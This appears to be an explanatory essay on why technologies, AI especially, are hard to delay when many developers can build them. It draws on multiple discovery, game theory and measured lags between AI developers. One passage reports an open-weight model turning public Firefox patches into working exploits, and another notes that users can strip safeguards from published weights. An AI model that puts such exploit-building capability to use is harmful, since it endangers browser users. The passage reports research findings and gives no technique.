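# Why a technology is hard to delay when many developers can build it

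## What it means to delay a technology

Delaying a technology means making it arrive later than it otherwise would. Scientists, companies and governments have tried this when they thought a technology was dangerous or wanted time to learn how to control it. How much time they gain depends largely on how many others can build the same technology and how far behind they are.

Suppose one laboratory is a year away from finishing a new machine and ten years ahead of all the others. Its staff decide that the machine is too dangerous, and stop. If the other laboratories keep working at the same pace, the nearest one finishes in eleven years, so the machine arrives ten years later than it would have. Now suppose that ten laboratories are within months of one another, and the second is three months behind the first. If the first stops with a year to go, it gives up the same project but delays the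 machine by only three months, from twelve months to fifteen.

A *developer* is any company, state, laboratory or person able to build the technology. The *frontier* is the most advanced version that anyone has built. The developer at the frontier is the *leader*, and those behind are *followers*. The *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which is ten years in the first case and three months in the second. *Restraint* is a developer's choice to stop, slow down or withhold something it could build or release. *Delay* is how much later a given capability arrives than it would have without the restraint. Nobody can observe when it would otherwise have arrived, which is one reason people disagree about the size of the delay. Restraint can also leave the frontier unchanged, as when a laboratory finishes a machine but keeps it from the public.

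*Steering* a technology changes which form of it people build, or in what order, rather than when. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the philosopher Langdon Winner (1986) drew a roughly similar distinction between the "yes or no" choice of whether to have something at all, such as a dam or an antiballistic missile, and the design choices that remain once somebody has decided to go ahead. His example of a design choice is the addition of electronic sorters to the existing mechanical tomato harvester, which changed the machine's effects on the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming.

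People who study threats to human survival often favour a form of steering called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order. This is attractive when there are many developers, because one of them can build a safer alternative without its rivals' consent. In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which subsidies and investment sustained until it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the study of existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2021) doubt that steering is any easier than a ban. It would require knowing years ahead which technologies that do not yet exist will be riskier, and then adjusting the speed of many interlinked fields across the world. Drago's example does not fully answer that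 objection, because the backers of renewables already knew what was wrong with coal.

### One developer, a few, or all of them

"Can anyone delay this technology?" can mean whether one developer can delay it, whether a small group can, or whether all developers can by acting together. The answers may well differ. Suppose there is an eleventh laboratory, six years behind the other ten. One laboratory that stops delays the machine by three months. The ten together could delay it by about six years, and all eleven could delay it for as long as they kept to their agreement and no newcomer appeared.

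The claim that a technology is hard to delay can therefore be weak or strong. The weak claim is that one developer's restraint delays the technology only briefly when others are close behind. Whether this holds depends on the size of the developer's lead, and it is false of the laboratory that was ten years ahead. The strong claim is that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Accepting it means answering "no" to all three questions, at least if the delay is supposed to last, and the claim needs much more evidence than the weak one.

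In practice people confuse the two. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, includes an example. William Dally, a senior vice president at the chip company NVIDIA, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", since the algorithms were public and available to all. That is a reason to doubt that any one company could delay AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, speaking of the experts who wanted a pause, said, "I don't think it's going to happen." But Congress could bind every developer in the United States, though not those abroad, so Blumenthal was predicting a decision that was partly his to make.

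### The claim that it will come anyway

The most careful statement of something like the strong claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that a neglected capability gets easier to reach as instruments and general understanding improve, so the number of people who could build it grows. Eventually one of them either comes upon it by an indirect route or finds the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

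Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work, or people might never develop some feasible technology even though research in general continued. The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices, and it gives no date for them. Even if it is true, research funding can bring one capability forward and delay another, and a society that has a capability need not use it.

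How much room this leaves for delay is easier to see with the idea of a *hazard rate*: the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Let the event be that somebody builds the machine, and let the hazard rate be a constant 1 percent a year. The chance that the machine exists after ten years is a little under 10 percent. After a century it is 63 percent, and after a thousand years it is as good as certain. With a hazard rate of 10 percent a year it is already 65 percent after the first decade. Both machines arrive in the end, as the conjecture requires, but the average wait is a hundred years for one and ten for the other. (Independent developers' hazard rates roughly add up, so ten developers at 1 percent each come to nearly 10 percent a year between them.)

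The condition about efforts ceasing matters too. If the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year and falls smoothly, halving every decade, the chance that anyone ever builds the machine is only about one in seven. The machine is certain to be built eventually only if the effort, or the ease of the task, keeps the hazard rate from falling like this.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further than Bostrom. In *The future of AI is already written*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, they argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses now. Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers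 for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

Cases of independent invention are excellent evidence for the weak claim, that a technology will arrive even if one developer gives up. If Hall had given up on his process for making aluminium in 1886, the world would still have had it from Héroult that year. These cases are much weaker evidence for the strong claim, that a technology will arrive even if every developer is restrained. Nobody was trying to stop aluminium, so its history does not show what would have happened if a law or a pact had held back both inventors.

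Barnett and colleagues list several failed attempts to prevent the spread of a technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers got the designs out. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Prevention appears to have succeeded with nuclear power and human cloning, but they argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. This leaves the narrower claim that prevention fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

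Drago replies that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, since its defenders can say that any technology people left unbuilt was not advantageous enough. He has a point, unless someone defines beforehand what counts as an overwhelming advantage. The same problem applies to a counterexample from Cremer and Kemp. The United States used weather modification in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques, and it "seems to have successfully curtailed" further research. The example alone cannot show whether states showed restraint over a powerful weapon or gave up something they did not much want.

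Cremer and Kemp's broader complaint is that people who assume a technology is inevitable see no point in studying how to stop it, and so rule out bans and moratoriums before comparing them with the alternatives. They notice that researchers who dismiss a halt to AI are often willing to discuss halting dangerous experiments in biology, and they have yet to see a convincing argument for why one should be more feasible than the other. They suspect that the difference lies in what the researchers want. Their criticism applies more to how people use Bostrom's conjecture than to the conjecture itself, which is compatible with a very long delay.

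Winner had described a similar confusion in an earlier book, *Autonomous Technology*. Writers on industrialization claim both that technology advances by its own momentum and that human beings freely choose every step. Some also treat the inevitable as a duty. The political scientist Myron Weiner, for example, wanted social scientists to ask how to speed up the changes of modernization. The lecture notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life* attribute to Winner the view that people "sleepwalk" through technological change, and that determinism is too passive because it ignores the real choices people face along the way. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same habit in essays by AI company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, which present the technology as a natural development and obscure the decisions of particular firms.

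The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago remarks that someone who truly believed a thing inevitable would not need to do anything to bring it about. That is a little unfair, since one can think an event certain and still want it sooner. But then its date depends on what people do. Barnett and colleagues concede this when they write that delay may be possible and that only forgoing the technology altogether is beyond us. That concession gives someone who wants ten years to make a machine safe most of what they were asking for.

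Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two camps. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that technology opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Dafoe rejects the charge that this view robs citizens of their agency, arguing that people who want to shape history are badly served by a naive model of what is possible. His account is useful because it identifies a cause. It also makes inevitability conditional, because the pressure to adopt a technology depends on how strong the competition is.

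### Two games between rivals

Game theory can describe that pressure simply. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each either stop or carry on. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. For now, only each developer's ranking of the outcomes matters. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

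In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A carries on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by carrying on and 3 by stopping. If B carries on, A gets 1 by carrying on and 0 by stopping. So A carries on, B reasons the same way, and they each get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the only equilibrium. Trust does not help, because even if A is certain that B will stop, A still gets more by carrying on. Changing the payoffs would help. If carrying on carried a penalty of 2, each would do better by stopping, whatever the other did.

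The *stag hunt* is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In this game, each side prefers to stop if and only if it expects the other to stop.

| Stag hunt | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A carries on** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only payoff that has changed is for carrying on alone, which is now worth 2 instead of 4. This might be the case if the developers believe the machine endangers its own builder, making it worse to win the race than to have no race. There are now two equilibria, one where both developers stop and one where both carry on, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these payoffs, A should stop if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop.

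Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, called the AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" on the grounds that all might be safer if they slowed down together, while any that slowed alone risked defeat. That description fits both tables, so the two games are easy to confuse. They differ in what a company would do if it were sure that the others had stopped. Fuller models of racing add more developers and let them choose their speed, but the same difference matters in them.

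Whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt also affects how much harm talk of inevitability can do. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk changes nothing, because both sides carry on whatever they believe about each other. In a stag hunt, a developer who hears that nobody will ever stop has good reason to carry on, and so makes the prediction come true. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) suggests that something similar may be happening with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. On the paper's account, if its arrival does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

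## How much time is lost when one developer stops

Suppose that several developers are trying to build the same machine, that none of them is ahead, and that each has the same constant hazard rate, *h*, of succeeding. They work independently, so *n* of them together have a hazard rate of *nh*. The average wait is one divided by the hazard rate, so the first success comes on average after

*T* = 1/(*nh*).

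If *k* of the developers withdraw, the hazard rate falls to (*n* − *k*)*h* and the average wait rises to *nT*/(*n* − *k*). Subtracting the original wait, *T*, gives the delay:

delay = *T* × *k*/(*n* − *k*).

The table applies this to a machine that would otherwise have taken 24 months on average.

| Developers | Withdrawals | New average wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 48 months | 24 months |
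| 5 | 1 | 30 months | 6 months |
| 20 | 1 | 25.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 5 | 3 | 60 months | 36 months |

Each withdrawal adds more time than the one before. With five developers, the first to leave adds 6 months, the second 10, the third 20, and the fourth 60. If the fifth leaves too, nobody builds the machine.

The original wait in the table is always 24 months, so each of the twenty developers is much less likely to succeed than each of the two. Suppose instead that any developer working alone would need ten years on average. With two developers, the average wait is five years, and a withdrawal adds another five. With five developers, the wait is 24 months, and a withdrawal adds six months. With twenty, the wait is six months, and a withdrawal adds about ten days.

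These figures are averages over two cases. When one of five equal developers withdraws, there is a four in five chance that another developer would have finished first anyway, and the withdrawal causes no delay. There is a one in five chance that the developer who left would have been first, and then the technology arrives 30 months later on average. Together, the two cases give an average delay of six months.

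The developers may differ in their hazard rates. If one accounts for a share *s* of the total, its withdrawal causes a delay of *T* × *s*/(1 − *s*). The withdrawal of a developer with half the total therefore causes a delay of 24 months whether it has one rival or nineteen, so counting the developers can be misleading. The sociologist Robert Merton described scientific genius similarly in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He thought that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them.

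### When one developer is ahead

A constant hazard rate suits a search that is as likely to succeed on one day as on any other, such as testing one chemical after another. In a large engineering project, work accumulates, so developers get closer to finishing with each step they complete. The time lost when one of them stops therefore depends on their order and how far apart they are in the work.

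If the followers don't rely on the leader's work, and would do the remaining work as fast as the leader would have, the leader's withdrawal delays the frontier by at most its lead. The delay may be shorter, because a follower might have overtaken the leader anyway, or might work harder once it sees a chance to be first. The same limit applies if the leader slows down without stopping, since a follower eventually passes it. A follower's withdrawal does not delay the frontier as long as the leader carries on.

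The delay can exceed the lead when the follower depends on the leader. Suppose a follower stays three months behind by copying each of the leader's advances, but would work at half the leader's speed on its own. If the leader stops with a year of work left, the follower catches up in three months and then needs two years to do the rest. The technology arrives after 27 months instead of 12, a delay of 15 months when the lead was only three.

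*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Brian Potter, 2025) describes a case of copying. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanizing rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Someone who counted Hancock as a second developer would therefore underestimate how long vulcanization would likely have been delayed if Goodyear had given up before making that sample.

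### Why the delay may be shorter than the formula suggests

When a developer stops, its staff, investors and customers can move to its rivals. In the example of five developers, if half of what the stopped developer contributed to the hazard rate moves to the other four, the delay falls from six months to less than three. If all of it moves, there is no delay.

A leader may also have been holding its rivals back. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the law professor Mark Lemley argues that the Wright brothers' patent lawsuits delayed better aircraft, built by Glenn Curtiss and others, by more than a decade. On that account, the Wrights would have brought good aeroplanes forward by leaving the business after their first flights. (Leaving it before them is another matter.)

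Sometimes all the developers are waiting for the same missing part. Suppose the 24 months consist of 18 months until somebody makes a good enough battery, followed by an average of six months of work. Losing one of the five developers then delays the technology by six weeks rather than six months, because it affects only the time after the battery arrives. Potter describes something like this in the history of the transistor. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, when a working one was almost certainly impossible with the available materials. Bell Labs sought a patent for its own transistor in 1948. Lilienfeld could have abandoned the idea in 1926 without delaying the transistor.

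Shared parts also make developers finish at about the same time. Lemley points out that if batteries suddenly became much cheaper and longer-lasting, many inventors would start making portable versions of devices that used to need a power outlet. Robert Noyce, who invented the integrated circuit within months of Jack Kilby, thought new materials explained the timing, and that somebody else would soon have invented the circuit if his company had not.

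Some research takes the same time however many people work on it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, which no number of engineers could do in ten minutes. Research teams can also duplicate each other's work. Twice as many workers with twice the machinery can make twice as many robots, but two teams that produce the same blueprint add little more than one would.

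Trammell proposes that the effective amount of research is the smaller of two quantities: the supply of researchers and equipment, and the amount of research that people can divide up, carry out at the same time and put back together with current tools. If a field already has more researchers than it can use in this way, losing a few causes hardly any delay. For example, if five developers must each run the same two-year trial and all start together, one can drop out and the result will still arrive after two years.

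Limits on parallel research also make it harder for the other developers to catch up. A rival cannot shorten its own trial by hiring the departing developer's staff, and a follower cannot close a two-year gap just by spending more. These limits therefore reduce the delay caused by one withdrawal when developers are about equal, but they protect the lead of a developer that is far ahead.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint in the past. That could change if AI systems take over research and their number grows very quickly. More chips would let them run more experiments side by side, but parts of each experiment would still have to wait for earlier results. If methods for working in parallel improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, these limits will not slow progress. If the methods improve more slowly, progress may accelerate less or only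 settle at a higher steady rate. Hardly anyone has measured how fast these methods improve, so it is hard to say how far a leader with automated research could pull ahead.

### The evidence from multiple discovery

The delay these models predict depends on how many other developers a technology has and how close they are to building it. Sociologists have tried to find out by counting *multiples*, discoveries or inventions that two or more people made independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, collected mostly from histories of science. Merton had 264 by 1961. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his proposal that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". A singleton is a discovery or invention that only one person or team made.

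The second discovery on such a list may come years or decades after the first. Ogburn and Thomas date the calculus to 1671 for Newton and 1676 for Leibniz, a gap of five years. They also include Gregor Mendel's results on heredity, from 1865, which three botanists rediscovered thirty-five years later, in 1900. For studying delay, the length of the gap matters more than the fact that both discoveries were made more than once.

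Lemley reviewed the histories of famous inventions, including the steam engine, telegraph, telephone, light bulb, aeroplane, television and laser. He concluded that nearly all came from several inventors working at about the same time, from a series of small improvements, or from both. The exceptions were mostly accidents, such as Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin in a contaminated sample. The clearest exception that came from deliberate work was the photocopier, which Chester Carlson invented decades before anyone else developed a similar technology.

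Howells and Katznelson disputed Lemley's facts about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), and Lemley defended his account in *Lemley Responds* (2011). His account has a separate problem as evidence about delay, because a series of small improvements can happen without rivals working on the same step. Even if Watt improved an existing engine, somebody else was not necessarily about to make the same improvement. When each inventor builds on the one before, removing one could hold up everyone who comes later.

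Lists of multiples are also selective, because people compile them by looking for multiples, and nobody counts all the discoveries that have only one author. Potter partly avoided this problem by starting from a list compiled for another purpose, Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which gave about 190 inventions between 1800 and 1970. For each invention, Potter looked for a second person who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, seriously tried to build it, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. Potter found at least one such person in 105 cases, or 55 percent. In 72 cases, or 38 percent, more than one effort had succeeded or come close.

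The 38 percent is the more useful figure, since describing a machine is much easier than building one. It is hard to tell whether that figure is too high or too low. Potter had to judge who had copied whom, so some of the pairs may not be independent. But once an invention is public, other people have little reason to invent it again, so the singletons include inventions that somebody else would have made a year or two later.

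### Ordinary ideas and important ones

The proportion of multiples is much lower among ordinary discoveries. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, collected several estimates in *How common is independent discovery?*. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current result. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Hill and Stein studied a database to which nearly all structural biologists submit their protein models before publication, and found that separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 percent of cases. American patent disputes over who invented something first give an estimate of about 0.02 percent of successful applications.

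Clancy then asks what would happen if the person working on an idea gave it up. If the chance of somebody else publishing it stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years, and the average delay is 33 to 50 years. At 10 percent a year, a figure Clancy uses to illustrate an important idea, the chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years falls to 12 percent, and the average delay falls to ten years.

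There is good evidence that important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge is fairly secure against the loss of any one researcher, but its minor branches are not. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody sees until later. That explains much of the difference between Potter's figures and Clancy's. If companies or states are already racing to build a technology, they have recognised its importance, so the low rates for ordinary papers do not apply and a developer who leaves is less likely to delay it.

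### Chance, and what counts as the same discovery

Even a high proportion of multiples does not prove that a technology was bound to arrive. Suppose that in some period each possible invention has one independent inventor on average, and that the number varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution. Then 37 percent of the inventions have no inventor, 37 percent have exactly one, and 26 percent have two or more. Historians see only the inventions that somebody made, and 42 percent of these are multiples. That is close to Potter's 38 percent, yet in this example more than a third of the possible inventions do not arrive during the period.

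The actual counts do not follow this pattern, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). Li and colleagues searched more than 40 million journal articles and found 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced their predecessors, in the sense that later authors cited the new paper without citing the sources behind it. They counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same predecessor. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s, using different mathematical systems. The number of papers per predecessor had a long tail, meaning that a few problems had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. They found the same shape in Merton's list, in another researcher's list of 1,434 multiples, and in 880 cases from protein research.

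Li and colleagues take this as support for Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable. The long tail is better evidence that only some problems are crowded. One withdrawal makes little difference in a crowded field, but the averages don't show whether a particular field is crowded. Li and colleagues also accept that funding and infrastructure affect when a breakthrough happens, so substantial delays remain possible.

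Their method also relies on a generous definition of "the same discovery". A paper and its most-cited source belonged to the same field 62 percent of the time, against 1.5 percent for random pairs, but two papers in the same field can still contain different discoveries. The conservation of energy is one of the best-known multiples, and Ogburn and Thomas list five people who discovered it in the 1840s. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that the discoverers' work, examined closely, was not really one simultaneous discovery. The number of multiples depends on how broadly "the same" is defined, and a narrow enough definition would leave none. For delay, the important question is whether the other version would have served the same purpose, as Church's system would have for many of the uses of Turing's.

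It is also easy to overcount independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a way to find simultaneous discoveries by computing a position for each paper and looking for pairs that lie very close together. Of 80 papers that the researchers examined, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries. But 30 of the 64 came from authors who had spread their own findings over several publications, which left only 34 with independent counterparts.

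Wars offer a rare chance to see what groups of researchers do without one another. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides moved steadily towards different topics rather than making the same discoveries in parallel. American and Soviet mathematicians also grew apart during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then got help from a Soviet mathematician whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

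These cases show that a discovery can stay within reach for decades without a second group making it. They are weaker evidence about a technology that both sides badly want, because the Americans had mostly been working on something else. Merton acknowledged that a list of multiples records who succeeded but not how many others were trying, so nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. If the number of researchers kept falling, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was warning funding agencies not to cut duplicate research as wasteful, because they might lose the discovery too.

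## How the ability to build spreads

The number of developers able to build a technology tends to grow, because a developer that succeeds leaves something for others to use, even if only the knowledge that the technology works. A leader with no close rivals today may have several by the time holding back would make a difference.

Being able to use a technology doesn't mean being able to build it. A company that downloads a rival's finished AI model can use it the same day but may still be unable to build the next one.

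### Ideas and people

Once a method is published, anyone with the skill and equipment can try it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having limited information. Followers lose time working out which details matter, and then they have to repeat the expensive training. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime.

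Publishing a defence can give others the means to attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

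Researchers who change employer take with them know-how that isn't in any paper, and they can use it within weeks. Some start rival companies, as former OpenAI staff did with Anthropic in 2021 and researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind did with the French company Mistral in 2023. Higher pay at leading American companies slows the flow of researchers to developers that are further behind, or reverses it. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior research scientist at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers who change jobs therefore probably do more to create new developers near the frontier than to help those far behind.

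Sometimes developers can match a rival's achievement after learning only that it is possible. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister, who in May 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy ran a faster mile 46 days later. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months, some of them using several times less *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into a model.

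It is hard to tell how much of this quick imitation the news caused. Landy had been within a few seconds of a four-minute mile since 1952. By mid-2024 every major AI laboratory was already publishing research on the idea behind o1, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Some of what looks like imitation may therefore have been simultaneous discovery, of the kind Merton counted. Only secrecy about the result can stop the news from prompting imitation, and a company that wants to sell the result cannot keep it secret for long.

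### Copying the finished product

Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, while developers of *closed* models keep them private and let customers use the model only through a service the developer controls. Publishing the weights spreads a capability as fast as people can download them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that nobody can undo publication because users can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them where no one is watching.

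People who use published weights still need hardware, but they soon no longer need the most expensive kind. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The main limit on this spread is that developers must choose to publish their weights, and they sometimes change their minds. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek succeeded with open ones, while Alibaba and Meta have shown signs of moving toward closed models.

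A follower can also pay to use a closed model, collect its answers and train on them, which is called *distillation*. This can be quick because it takes little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its model Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it.

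Distillation has limits. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. To build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, a follower also has to work out its own training by trial and error. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute, but not a tenfold one. A leader can also block distillation by keeping its best model to itself. That is a reason to expect that if a widely copied leader holds back, the delay will be longer than its lead suggests.

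A follower can steal what the leader meant to keep to itself. Copying may take very little time once the thief has access, so security has to slow the spread. It is hard to know how often theft happens, because successful thieves keep it secret. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that American intelligence officials now fear China could steal AI companies' work on breaking encryption. The companies are largely responsible for their own security.

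### The falling cost of a given result

A developer that copies nothing still gets closer to any fixed level of performance as the cost of reaching it falls. Suppose that reaching the level costs *C* today, that the cost falls by a factor of *g* every year, and that a developer can spend *B*. It can afford the project after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*) years.

A developer with a tenth of the money it needs to build a technology must wait about 25 months if the cost falls threefold a year, or 12 months if it falls tenfold a year.

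Figures from Epoch AI suggest how fast the compute needed to train a capable model has fallen. The group combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as many and scores 146. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with roughly an eleventh of the compute, although the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. Distillation may account for some of the difference.

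Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and did about as well on AISI's short tasks, cost $0.28. The drop was much smaller for another pair, from $15.17 with Opus 4.6 to $6.12 with GLM-5.2. American companies sell cheap models too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test.

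### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI tried to slow the spread of GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. In February it announced the model and published a paper about it, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, as well as the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. At first it released only a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August.

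The paper gave enough detail for others to replicate the model. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a version of the same size, but he decided not to release it after talking with OpenAI. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their version. They had reconstructed the training data from OpenAI's description, adapted the code of a similar model and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its full version on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

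The public got a model the size of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced its own, when two graduates released their replication. Most of the groups that replicated the model kept their versions private, but one release was enough to give the public access. OpenAI's caution delayed that access but not the development of the most advanced models, since the company had already built GPT-2.

In September 2026, OpenAI similarly planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Rebuilding Astra would take more than two graduates and $50,000, but the developers able to do it are large companies with strong reasons to try.

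### How far behind the followers are

Several groups now measure the lag between AI developers. They usually ask how long ago the leading models performed as well as the follower's best model does today.

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
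| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and US models, general ability, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |

The Chinese average covers gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It is also unclear whether the gaps are closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber ability fell from 6–10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's new range, and Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly.

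Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, o1 after eight and a half months, and Claude Opus 4.5 in less than five. They conclude that the time halves with each era. That conclusion rests on only three eras, though, and by the time open models caught up, the leading developers had released better models.

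One leading developer may stay ahead of another for only weeks. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the latest of the three eras, down from 120 days in the second and 213 in the first. If the two companies took turns in first place at that pace, cancelling one model would delay advances at the frontier by about seven weeks.

### What the gaps leave out

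A follower that is six months behind on these measures won't necessarily reach the leader's present level in six months. If it progresses at half the leader's speed, it will need a year. Past scores don't show how long it will take.

Public test scores also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they prefer Fable for daily work. However, AISI's testers made no special effort to improve open models' performance, so their results may slightly underestimate those models.

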